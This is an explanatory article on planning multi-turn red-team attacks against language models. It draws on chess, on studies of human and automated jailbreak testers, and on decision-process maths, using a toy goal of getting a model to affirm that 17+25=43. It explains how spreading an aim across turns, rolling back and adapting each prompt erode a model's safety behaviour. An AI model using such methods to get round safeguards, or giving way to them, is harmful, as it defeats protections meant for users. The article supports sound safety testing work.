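# Planning several turns ahead when red teaming language models

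## Red-team conversations and the comparison with chess

Red teaming a language model means trying to bring out behaviour its developer does not want. The name comes from the United States military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the practice later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning. Red teaming has no settled procedure. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than five hundred words.

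In a red-team test, a person or another model, called the tester, writes prompts for the language model under test, called the target. A judge, also a person or a model, scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour being tested for. *CART* (2026) calls the tester a Challenger, while other papers use attacker, auditor or red teamer. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test goals for which the judge counts at least one success.

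### From one prompt to a conversation

The simplest test consists of one prompt and one reply. In a conversation the tester reads the reply and sends another prompt, and each prompt together with its reply makes a turn. A conversation differs from a string of separate tests because the target's input at each turn includes everything that came before. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

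$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$

where $q_t$ is the prompt at turn $t$, $M$ is the target, $r_t$ is its reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier prompts and replies. The same prompt can therefore draw a different reply when the history behind it changes.

Some behaviour needs several turns by definition, such as when a target gives the right answer and then drops it under pressure. Other behaviour could appear in a single reply but seldom does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety mechanisms, many of which are most reliable when a harmful aim is explicit and contained in one prompt. A conversation can spread the aim over prompts that each look harmless, and the target may already have accepted part of the framing by the time the request becomes plain.

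The evidence that extra turns help is mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single adversarial prompts for the same harmful aims and found that the conversations exposed more failures. However, a separate tool wrote the single prompts, so the number of turns was not the only difference. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) made a closer comparison and found that identical content could produce different outcomes depending on whether it arrived in one prompt or several. Resistance to one form did not guarantee resistance to the other. *M2S* (2025) found that single prompts condensed from multi-turn attacks could do as well as the originals or better, so a failure found at turn six may not have required six turns. But those prompts were condensed from attacks that had already been found, so the result does not show that a search over single prompts would have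 found the same failures.

### Three ways of conducting a conversation

Suppose a tester wants the target to agree that 17 + 25 = 43, although the correct sum is 42. The judge scores a reply 1 if it affirms the false sum and 0 otherwise.

A tester with a fixed plan writes every prompt in advance and sends them all, whatever the target replies. A single-prompt test is a fixed plan with only one prompt. In a longer plan, the tester might ask for the sum of 18 and 25, then mention that a textbook's answer key gives 43, then ask the target to confirm 43. If the target responds to the second prompt by asking whether the book really has 18 + 25, the tester sends the third anyway and leaves the question unanswered. This is clumsy, but it takes little effort, and sending every target the same words makes results easier to compare across models.

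With an adaptive plan, the tester reads each reply before choosing the next prompt. Here the tester would answer the question (the book has 17 + 25) and continue from there. Zhang and colleagues call this mode online and the other offline, and their experiments give some support to the online mode. They ran five published attack methods on 159 harmful behaviours, allowed each at most ten interactions with the target, and counted a success only when three judges agreed. The two methods that write prompts online ranked first and second on all four targets. On GPT-4o they reached 67.3% and 59.8%, against 44.7% for the best offline method; on GPT-5 the figures were 25.2% and 18.3% against 11.3%. The methods also differ in other respects, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the gap may reflect better use of the target's replies. *CART* describes a drawback of adapting, which is that an early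 success can draw the search towards more attacks of the same kind.

Before sending a prompt, a tester who plans ahead considers several candidates, the likely replies to each, and the follow-ups that each reply would allow. In an invented example, the target has just answered 42 and the tester wants it to agree to 43. The blunt question "It's 43, isn't it?" succeeds one time in ten. Otherwise the target writes out the addition, and the tester expects it not to change its answer after that. Mentioning the answer key never succeeds immediately, but four times in ten it leads the target to ask about a misprint, and a good follow-up then succeeds half the time. The probability of success is therefore 0.1 for the blunt question and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the answer key. A tester who looks two turns ahead would choose the answer key, even though the blunt question is more likely to succeed on the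 next reply. The value of a point in the conversation is the score a tester can expect to reach from there.

A tester who plans several turns ahead can plan again after each actual reply from the model, rather than sticking to the original plan.

### What chess contributes

Chess players have long had words for this kind of thinking. *ZeroSumEval* (2025), which evaluates language models by having them compete, includes chess because the game requires thinking several steps ahead and anticipating the opponent's moves. Five ideas from chess also apply to red teaming.

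| Idea | In chess | In a red-team conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Move | White moves a piece | The tester sends a prompt |
| Reply | Black moves a piece | The target answers |
| Branching | How many continuations a position allows | How many prompts the tester considers, times the kinds of reply to each |
| Depth | How many moves ahead the player reads | How many turns ahead the tester plans |
| Evaluation | An estimate of who stands better, made before the game ends | An estimate of how promising the conversation is, made before the behaviour appears |

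In both chess and red-team conversations, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each turn. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 ways to play the first move on each side. A tester who considers three prompts per turn and sorts the replies into four kinds faces 12 branches after one turn, 144 after two and 1,728 after three. Chess players examine only a few lines to a limited depth and evaluate the positions they reach. A tester who plans ahead likewise needs some rule for choosing which conversations to continue.

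### Where the comparison breaks down

A chess player usually assumes that the opponent, who wants the opposite result, will find the most damaging reply, and so judges each line of play by its worst outcome. This assumption fits most red-teaming targets badly. A language model may refuse a request, but it does not ordinarily choose the refusal that will cause the tester the most trouble three turns later. Testers need to know how likely each reply is, because planning for the worst possible reply would lead them to reject approaches that usually work.

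Training provides an exception where the comparison with chess is close to literal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which an attacking and a defending model train against each other. Each produces private reasoning before it answers, and the opponent receives only the public answer, which serves as a move. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything.

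The second difference is chance. Most chat systems draw their replies at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt after the same history can succeed once and fail the next time. Backgammon, with its dice, is a better model than chess in this respect. Some testers exploit the randomness by asking for the same reply again and again. One practitioner interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) described people who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get toxic text twelve times, and call the model 12% toxic. Whether or not that label is apt, the count is more informative than a single success.

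Red teamers also can't list every legal move, as a chess program can, because a prompt can be any text. A practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) called red teaming a very hard exploration problem because nobody could ever traverse the space of possible prompts. A tester's tree therefore contains only prompts that people or models have produced, and even a thorough search of it doesn't show how the target model would respond to the rest.

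The attacks a tester thinks of depend in turn on the instructions. Feffer and colleagues gave one attacking model 45 versions of red-team instructions and sent 22,500 attacks to five open-weight targets. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced higher success rates than descriptions in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Organisations had written the original instructions for people, but a model carried them out, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

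*Game Arena* (2026), another competition for language models, notes in explaining its chess prompt that the best move in chess depends only on the current position. The record of earlier moves helps at most in adapting to a particular opponent. In a conversation, the position is the whole transcript, because the earlier turns remain in the target's input. Two conversations that end with the same exchange about 17 + 25 can therefore still be different positions.

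The last difference favours the tester, who can often take moves back. Rollback means returning a conversation to an earlier turn and continuing differently. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a controller can advance, retry the turn, go back or stop after each reply. One practitioner in Inie and colleagues' study described using rollback when a story had gone off course: "You just have to undo until there are no more werewolves." With rollback, the tester can look ahead by sending a prompt, reading the real reply and going back to try another. Predicting replies then mainly saves calls to the target. Prediction matters more when those calls are limited or the interface does not allow rollback.

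### How human testers actually work

The study by Inie and colleagues is the fullest early account of people who red team language models, and it describes little that resembles chess. They interviewed 28 practitioners in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT had made language models easy to access. They started with the people most active in online discussion of red teaming and asked each for further names. The interviewees included security specialists, researchers, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the interviewers also began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversations more productive.

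More than half of the participants did not see the activity as planned or deliberate. One compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". Apart from the professionals, most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. The paper uses the term "reflection-in-action", from Donald Schön's work on how professionals think on the job, in which a person tries something, sees what happens and revises the approach while still at work. This corresponds to an adaptive plan made one reply at a time.

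Some participants in the study did plan. One laid out tests as a grid, and another described a usual opening for a conversation that they had tried many times. According to the study, the work can still count as a planning problem, one with no clear stopping point and no complete list of solutions. Several people also stressed intuition, and one spoke of snap judgements about what would work. Chess players would call that evaluation, and strong players do a good deal of it without calculating long sequences of moves. Interviews are poor at detecting lookahead that people do quickly and never put into words.

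The study also dates from a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed and participants watched attacks stop working from week to week. In *LLM red teamers*, a news report on the study's publication in PLOS One, Inie said that specific attack wording rarely transfers between models, but that the general theory had held up well since the interviews (Dolan, 2025). She was referring to the strategies and reasoning the study catalogued, so her comment doesn't show whether testers improvise as much today.

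Later studies describe red teaming as more organised, though the people doing it are not always more experienced. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced testers and product managers. More than half had less than a year's experience. For such workers, employers and clients decide part of the plan before any conversation begins, including which models and harms to test.

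Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, measured how often experienced testers could jailbreak defended models. Most of the testers had tested at least three leading models before release, and they worked from a catalogue of approaches built up over dozens of commercial projects. Each had at most thirty minutes per harmful behaviour and could use as many turns as they liked. Up to three people tried each of 240 behaviours, and human reviewers and a model checked the claimed successes. Against three open defences, the testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six single-turn automated attacks combined. Successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

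About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the extra turns caused the success, because Li and colleagues had no group of people restricted to a single prompt. They also urge caution in comparing their testers with the automated attacks, since the two differed in human skill, number of turns and freedom to react all at once. They also did not record whether anyone looked ahead.

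Other data favor automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6% in *Crucible*, a collection of records from users attempting red-team challenges. Only 3–5% of users automated anything. They chose to do so and may well have been more skilled, so the gap does not measure how much automation would help everyone else. It does suggest that the human lead in the 2024 experiment depended on the tasks and on the automated attacks then available.

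In the comparison with chess, red teaming is a search over conversations, but only one of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed approached it that way. The interviewees built or reused red-team datasets, and most were doctoral students. Twenty described red teaming as exploration or search, in the language of reinforcement learning, and talked about coverage and efficiency. But 19 of the 22 worked on single prompts, and two of the three who worked on conversations thought of the task as detecting bad content.

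## How to calculate the value of a planned sequence of prompts

Calculating the value of the answer-key plan in the previous section, 0.2, took only one multiplication. Longer plans branch at every reply and may need a different follow-up on each branch, so calculating their value requires a more systematic method. Researchers usually treat the conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

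### The parts of the model

The state, $s$, is everything so far that could affect what happens next. In most papers this means the tester's goal and the transcript. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) also includes in the state the private reasoning that its attacking model writes before each prompt. The target receives neither that reasoning nor the goal.

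The action, $q$, is the tester's next prompt. The target then samples a reply, $y$, with probability $P(y \mid s, q)$, which depends on the conversation so far, $s$, and the new prompt. Adding the prompt and the reply to the transcript produces the next state, $s'$. *There are Levels to It* (2025) defines the step from one state to the next in this way.

The score, $R(s)$, is the judge's rating of the conversation at that point, usually between 0 and 1. It is different from $r_t$, which stood for a reply in the previous section. Reinforcement learning researchers call the score the reward, and it can depend on more than the target's behaviour. In *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), it ranges from −1 to 1, and the attacking model receives −1 when it refuses to write a prompt.

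The model has two more parameters. The horizon, $T$, is the maximum number of turns in the conversation. The discount, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later score counts relative to an immediate one. With $\gamma = 1$, a later score counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score one turn away counts for 90% of its value and a score two turns away for 81%. A tester using $\gamma = 0.9$ would prefer a 0.30 chance of success at turn two to a 0.40 chance at turn five, because the three extra turns reduce the 0.40 to about 0.29.

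The "Markov" assumption is that the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The full transcript meets this condition if the target is a fixed model that receives no other input. But two conversations that differ by one early word are different states, so a tester will hardly ever reach the same state twice and can't simply look up what happened last time. Park and colleagues point out that this makes training methods that compare repeated states hard to use in open-ended text.

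### The two Bellman equations

The value of a state is the score the tester can expect from there on. Equations that define the value of one state through the values of the states after it carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, an experiment on steering audits that a later section describes, give two of them for red teaming. In the symbols used here, the first is

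$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid s, q)} \left[ V^{\pi}(s') \right]$

The tester's policy, $\pi$, is the probability that this tester would send each possible prompt in state $s$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the variables in its subscript, which are the prompt from the tester's policy and the reply from the target. So $V^{\pi}(s)$, the value of a conversation under the tester's usual prompts, is its current score plus the discounted average value of the possible conversations one turn later.

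The second equation assumes the best next prompt instead of the usual one:

$V^{*}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \, \max_{q} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid s, q)} \left[ V^{*}(s') \right]$

Here $\max_q$ means that the tester calculates the average for every candidate prompt and takes the highest. The formula still averages over replies because the tester chooses the prompt but not the reply. $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of the conversation if, at this turn and every later one, the tester chooses the best of the candidate prompts that someone has written.

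Both equations use values that the tester doesn't have yet, so the tester works backwards from the horizon. No turns follow the last one, so the value after it is just the score, $V(s) = R(s)$. The tester then calculates values for the states with one turn left, then for those with two, and so on back to the start. The length of the transcript shows how many turns remain.

### A worked example with two turns

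Suppose again that the tester wants the target to agree that 17 + 25 = 43. The conversation lasts two turns and is scored only after the second, with 1 if the target affirms the false sum and 0 otherwise. Opening A shows the target a worksheet with the answer 43, and the target either corrects it firmly or hedges. Opening B asks how carrying works in addition, and the target either goes through an example or states the general rule. After any of these replies, the tester can follow up with X, which asks whether the sum is 43, or with Y, which adds that a teacher has confirmed 43. All the numbers are invented.

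| Opening | Reply | Probability of the reply | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm correction | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A | Hedge | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | Worked example | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | General rule | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The calculation starts from the end. After a firm correction the better follow-up is X, worth 0.10, and after a hedge it is Y, worth 0.50. After the worked example it is X, worth 0.40, and after the general rule it is Y, worth 0.20. Weighting each of these by the probability of the reply gives the value of each opening to a tester who adapts:

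A: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22

B: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30

The tester should open with B, and $V^{*}$ at the start of the conversation is 0.30. The hedge after A is the most promising position in the table, but the target hedges too rarely to make A the better opening. If the probability of a hedge were $p$ instead of 0.3, opening with A would be worth 0.10 + 0.40$p$, which exceeds the value of B only when $p$ is above one half. The tester's estimate of this probability can therefore be quite far off without leading to the wrong opening.

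Suppose a tester with the same four prompts chooses by tossing a coin at each turn, so that the policy $\pi$ gives each available prompt a probability of one half. By the first equation, opening A is worth 0.1425 and opening B 0.1875, so $V^{\pi}$ at the start is 0.165. The expected success rate is little more than half what it was before, although the target and the prompts are the same. A low success rate can therefore reflect the tester's poor choices as well as the target's resistance.

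### What adapting is worth

A tester with a fixed plan has to choose the follow-up before reading the reply. There are four such plans in the example:

- A then X: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10
- A then Y: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.185
- B then X: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225
- B then Y: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

The best fixed plan, B then X, has a 0.225 probability of success, compared with 0.30 for the tester who adapts. Adapting therefore adds 0.075, or an average of 75 more successes per thousand conversations. Both testers send two prompts per conversation, so the gain requires no additional calls to the target. The two testers differ only in whether they adapt, whereas the published comparison of online and offline attacks involved other differences too.

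The gain from adapting is smaller for opening A, at 0.22 − 0.185 = 0.035. The best fixed plan after A always sends Y. When the reply is a correction, which happens 70% of the time, Y is 0.05 worse than the best follow-up. After B, always sending X is 0.15 worse than the best follow-up in half of the conversations. The gain therefore depends on how often the reply changes the best follow-up and how much worse the wrong one is, and it is zero if one follow-up is best after every reply.

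With correct probabilities the gain can never be negative, because a tester who adapts is free to ignore the replies. In symbols, if $Q(y, q)$ is the chance that follow-up $q$ succeeds after reply $y$,

$\mathbb{E}_{y} \left[ \max_{q} Q(y, q) \right] \ge \max_{q} \mathbb{E}_{y} \left[ Q(y, q) \right]$

On the left the tester reads the reply and then chooses; on the right the tester chooses first.

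This is relevant to how researchers design automated testers. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacking model to write its whole plan before the conversation starts. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) calls this approach open-loop and criticises it as inflexible because the plan does not change with the target's replies. The criticism is right in principle, but how much a fixed plan loses depends on the numbers, and for opening A the loss would be hard to detect in a small experiment. A later system, *SEMA-Auto* (2026), has the attacking model read each reply and decide whether to continue.

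The guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the tester opens with B but swaps the probabilities for the two replies, and so sends Y after the worked example and X after the general rule. The plan's value is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, which is lower than the value of any of the four fixed plans.

### When to average and when to assume an opponent

The calculations so far have averaged over the target's replies. In this kind of search, called expectimax, the tester maximises value at its own turns and takes the expected value at the target's. A minimax search instead assumes, as a chess player does, that the target will give the reply that is worst for the tester.

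Under the minimax assumption, opening A is worth 0.10, because the target would always give the firm correction. Opening B is worth 0.20, because the target would always state the general rule. The tester again picks B. If the tester instead assumes the target will give the reply most useful to the tester, A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.40, so the tester picks A. Minimax and averaging lead to the same choice in this example, but only because of the particular numbers. If the probability of a hedge were 0.6, a tester who averages would choose A, at 0.34 to 0.30, while a minimax tester would still choose B.

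Hajishirzi's AI lecture slides, *Expectimax*, use the arcade game Pac-Man to show how a wrong assumption about the opponent can affect results. A player using minimax won all five games against ghosts that hunted it and all five against ghosts that moved at random, with average scores of 483 and 493. A player using expectimax also won all five games against the random ghosts, with a slightly higher average of 503, but it won only one of five against the hunting ghosts and averaged −303. Wrongly assuming random ghosts therefore did much more harm than wrongly assuming hunting ones. That asymmetry doesn't carry over directly to red teaming, because each average comes from only five games and Pac-Man can lose everything in one bad encounter, while a tester can't.

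Unjustified optimism mostly wastes a tester's calls. An ordinary deployed model doesn't choose its replies to frustrate the test, so the tester should average over its possible replies. This holds even for a target that refuses most of the time, because the probabilities in the average already account for frequent refusals. Hajishirzi sets a quiz question about an opponent who plays the strongest move 80% of the time and a random move otherwise. The answer is still expectimax, with most of the probability on the strong move.

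Minimax makes sense when an opponent responds to the tester's plan, such as the defending model in the self-play training described earlier, or a developer who watches the test and blocks whatever has just worked. (If one side has to commit to a strategy first and the other then responds, the right model is a Stackelberg game, which belongs with the use of attacks to improve defences.) Minimax also suits a tester who wants a guarantee. Opening B has at least a 0.20 chance of success whichever of its two replies arrives. This holds however likely each reply is, as long as the list of replies is complete.

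Assuming the best reply can be reasonable when the tester can roll back the conversation. Suppose the tester may redraw the first reply as often as it likes and then send a single follow-up. It can send A until it gets the hedge, for a value of 0.50, or send B until it gets the worked example, for a value of 0.40. A takes about 3.3 openings on average and B takes two, so A is the better choice only if calls to the target are cheap.

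Minimax only needs the judge to put conversations in the right order, but averaging also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Hajishirzi's slides give an example in which one branch has scores of 0 and 40 and the other has 20 and 30. With equal probabilities, the second branch has the higher average, 25 to 20. Squaring all four scores keeps their order, but the first branch then has the higher average, 800 to 650. The second branch has the better worst case both before and after squaring. The success probabilities in the worked example have a definite meaning, so averaging them is safe. With a judge that marks replies out of 100, someone has to decide whether one reply marked 80 is as good as two marked 40.

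### Which score to maximise

The example counted only the score after turn two, but many judges score every turn and give partial credit. Suppose the judge gives the first reply 0.15 after opening A and 0.05 after opening B, whatever the model replies. A full success at turn two still scores 1 and a failure 0. With the same probabilities as before, the choice of opening now depends on which scores the tester adds up.

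| Objective | Opening A | Opening B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next score only (greedy) | 0.15 | 0.05 | A |
| Final score | 0.22 | 0.30 | B |
| Sum, with the second turn discounted at 0.9 | 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.348 | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32 | A |
| Peak score | 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.15 = 0.337 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335 | A |
| Any score above 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | B |

A greedy tester compares only the next scores, so it picks A and misses B's better second turn. The discounted sum is more troubling, because a tester who uses it looks ahead correctly and still picks A. Removing the discount doesn't change the choice, since the totals are then 0.37 for A and 0.35 for B. B would win only if a point at turn two counted for more than 1.25 points at turn one. The sum lets the extra 0.10 that A scores at the first turn offset a lower chance of success. That may be what the tester wants, but if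 the question is whether the target ends up endorsing 43, the early points are irrelevant.

(Starting the Bellman equation one step earlier, before the opening, would multiply both sums by another 0.9. The ranking would stay the same.)

To plan for the peak score, the tester needs to know which replies receive partial credit. In the table, A's peak is 1 when the follow-up succeeds and 0.15 when it fails, which puts A ahead by 0.002. Suppose instead that the 0.15 is an average, with the judge giving 0 to a firm correction and 0.5 to a hedge. The discounted sum stays the same because it depends only on averages. But A's expected peak falls to 0.295, which puts B ahead, because the 0.5 now comes in conversations where the follow-up was already likely to succeed.

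Papers on automated red teaming use similar terms but score conversations differently. *SEMA* runs its plan against a training target and scores only the last reply, including how closely it matches the original goal. Park and colleagues score every turn and train on the sum, with $\gamma = 1$ so that discounting would not obscure the effect they were studying. Guo and colleagues give a conversation 1 if any turn passes a threshold of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as in the last row of the table. Jao and Lampinen estimate a conversation's value with a discounted sum, using $\gamma = 0.9$, but report the peak score of the audit. This difference may matter little when conversations with high totals also tend to have high peaks, but in the variant with the 0.5 hedge, the best opening depends on which measure is used.

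The differences between the objectives are clearest in longer conversations. Suppose one conversation scores 0.3 on each of five turns, and another scores 0 four times and then 1. The first has the higher sum, 1.5 to 1, although the target never fully showed the behaviour in it. If the target instead affirms 43 at turn three and retracts it at turn five, the peak is 1 and the final score is 0. An evaluator worried about harmful content would count that as a failure, since the user has already read the reply, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the target can be permanently talked out of a correct answer would not. Letting the tester stop at the first success removes most of the difference between the final score and success on any turn. *SEMA-Auto* trains its attacking model to decide when to stop and rewards it for the last reply in the conversation.

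The Bellman equations can handle all of these. For the final score, the tester sets $R(s)$ to zero for every turn before the last. For the peak, the tester sets $R(s)$ to the amount by which a turn's score exceeds the previous best. With $\gamma = 1$, these amounts add up to the highest score reached.

Partial credit would be easier to defend if it showed how close a conversation was to success. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on logged conversations by estimating the chance of success on a later turn for each range of the current score. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that chance was two to five times higher once the score left the lowest fifth of the scale. Further increases in the score added little, and for most combinations of benchmark and target, the chance in the top fifth was below the average for all conversations. They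 conclude that the score works as a coarse threshold. High scores predict success poorly partly because their system keeps a turn only if it beats the best score so far, so it tends to stall once that score is high. Still, the result does not support trading a real chance of success for an extra 0.10 from the judge at turn one.

A tester therefore has to choose the objective before the search begins. The search will find conversations that score well on whatever objective it is given. Opening A scores higher on some rows of the table and opening B on others, so someone who chose the objective afterwards could defend either opening.

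### When the target has hidden state

The transcript may leave out something that affects the replies, such as a system prompt that the tester can't read or a switch to a different model for some requests. Novikova and colleagues include the target's latent safety disposition in the full state, so they call their own Markov decision process an approximation.

The model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. Instead of knowing the state, the tester keeps a belief, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, defines as a probability distribution over the possible states given the history. If $z$ is the hidden fact and $D$ is everything the tester has observed, the belief is

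$b(z) = \Pr(z \mid D)$

After each reply, the tester updates the belief about $z$ by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each $z$ by the probability of that reply if $z$ were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The Bellman equations keep the same form, but the state now includes the belief, and the probability of a reply becomes an average over the possible values of $z$.

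For opening A, suppose half of all deployments have a lenient system prompt, under which the target hedges half the time, and half have a strict one, under which it hedges one time in ten. The average probability of a hedge is still 0.3. A hedge raises the probability that the deployment is lenient from 0.5 to 0.83, and a firm correction lowers it to 0.36. If Y succeeds after a hedge with probability 0.58 on a lenient deployment and 0.10 on a strict one, its average probability of success after a first hedge is still 0.50. The original table was therefore correct for a single conversation without rollback, and the hidden system prompt does not change the calculation.

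The simpler model fails when the tester can roll back the conversation. After a firm correction, the tester can return to the start, and the target's input is then the same as before, but the tester now has evidence that a hedge is less likely. The chance of a hedge is about 0.24 on the second attempt and about 0.16 after three corrections in a row, so waiting for one takes six openings on average instead of 3.3. The reward for waiting is also smaller. Strict deployments hedge too if the tester asks often enough, so when a hedge arrives, the deployment is strict half the time and Y succeeds only 34% of the time. Waiting for a hedge seemed to be worth 0.50, but it is worth less than the 0.40 from opening B, provided that B works equally well on both kinds of deployment.

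When the target has hidden state, the tester's record must therefore include abandoned branches. Novikova and colleagues build their system around this difference between what the tester remembers and what the target receives. When a turn fails to raise the score, the system removes it from the conversation sent to the target but notes it in a short written summary, and the attacking model plans from that summary. The summary takes the place of a proper belief about the hidden state. They report that versions using the raw conversation instead did no better, which they offer as evidence that little is lost by using the summary. This result supports compressing the record, but it is weaker evidence about the target's hidden disposition, which neither version observed.

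Hidden state also gives the tester a reason to send prompts that cannot succeed themselves. A harmless question that lenient and strict deployments answer differently would score zero on its own turn, so a greedy tester would never ask it. But the answer helps the tester choose a better follow-up, and the second Bellman equation includes this benefit once the belief is part of the state.

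## Predicting how the target will reply

The worked example in the previous section began with a table of reply probabilities. A real tester has to estimate them, and an error can lead the tester to choose a worse prompt. For example, a tester who believed that the target hedged 60% of the time after opening A, when the true figure was 30%, would choose A and succeed 22% of the time instead of 30% with B.

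### Forecasting kinds of reply

A tester planning ahead needs to predict which follow-up will suit the target's reply, not the reply's exact wording, which no one can predict. Replies that suit the same follow-up can therefore go into one category. If, after a given opening, one follow-up works better when the target firmly corrects the tester and another works better when it hedges, corrections and hedges belong in separate categories. Finer categories leave fewer observations in each. Targets sometimes reply in ways that nobody listed, so it also helps to keep a category for those replies.

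The forecast should give a probability for each kind of reply instead of naming the most likely one. Opening A draws a firm correction 70% of the time. A tester who plans only for that reply values A at 0.10 and never prepares Y. The true value is 0.22, and about two-thirds of it comes from the hedged replies that the tester ignored.

To check forecasts, the tester writes them down before sending the prompt and compares them with what the target then does. A common measure is the Brier score:

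$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability of a given kind of reply, $o_i$ is 1 if that kind arrived and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If there are several kinds of reply, the tester adds up the squared errors for all of them.

If a reply has true probability $p$ and the tester always forecasts $f$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. The first term comes from the target's randomness, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. The target hedges after opening A 30% of the time, so a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. A tester who is certain that the target will never hedge is right 70% of the time but scores 0.30 on average, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5.

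Good forecasts are also calibrated, which means that events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a tester could achieve it by forecasting an event's overall frequency for every prompt, which wouldn't help them choose between prompts. Forecasts therefore also need to beat a simple baseline. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), a study of how language models predict opponents in a game, uses a constant forecast of 0.5 and the frequency of each action so far as baselines.

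The comparison also needs enough replies. If the target hedges 30% of the time, the hedging rate in a sample of 20 replies has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size is usually enough to rule out a true rate of 60%, but not one of 40%.

### Four sources of predictions

| Source | Access needed | Main cost | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's experience | Earlier conversations with this target or similar ones | The tester's time | Seldom, unless the tester records forecasts in advance |
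| A planning model's written reasoning | A capable language model | Tokens for the planning model | The conversation departs from the plan, or the judge's score falls |
| A stand-in model | A model that resembles the target | Computing time or calls to the stand-in | Plans that work on the stand-in fail on the target |
| Sampling the target, then rolling back | An interface that allows rollback | Calls to the target | Estimates vary from sample to sample, and vary less in larger samples |

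Experience with the target is the easiest source of predictions for a tester who has it, but it goes out of date when a developer updates the target. People also tend to remember surprising replies better than routine ones. A planning model has no such experience unless someone supplies it, and its predictions are often implicit. For example, a plan that moves from a general question to a narrower one depends on the target answering the first, but it may not include the probability of that happening. Asking the planning model for the probability of the expected reply at each turn makes its predictions testable.

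To predict the target's replies, the tester can sample replies from a stand-in model, such as an earlier version of the target or an open-weight model of similar size and training. Sampling the stand-in 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of its behavior, but the target may behave differently. If the stand-in hedges 60% of the time and the target 30%, more samples won't reduce the error.

Two models can respond very differently to the same prompts. In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that prompts developed against Llama 2 7B succeeded 75.8% of the time on Vicuna 7B, but prompts developed against Vicuna succeeded only 3.5% of the time on Llama 2. They tested finished prompts, so their results measure reply prediction only indirectly. Still, a tester who used Vicuna to predict Llama 2's replies would probably expect many successes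 that never came, and would soon find out. A tester who used Llama 2 to predict Vicuna's replies might discard prompts that would have worked and, never having sent them, would not notice the mistake.

Sampling the target avoids this problem but uses up calls quickly. If a tester considers three candidate prompts per turn, samples each 20 times, and sorts the replies into four kinds, the first turn takes 60 calls. Each of the 12 resulting branches needs another 60, so looking two turns ahead takes 780 calls. These samples are also real attempts, so if one of them shows the behaviour, the tester has already found what the plan was meant to find.

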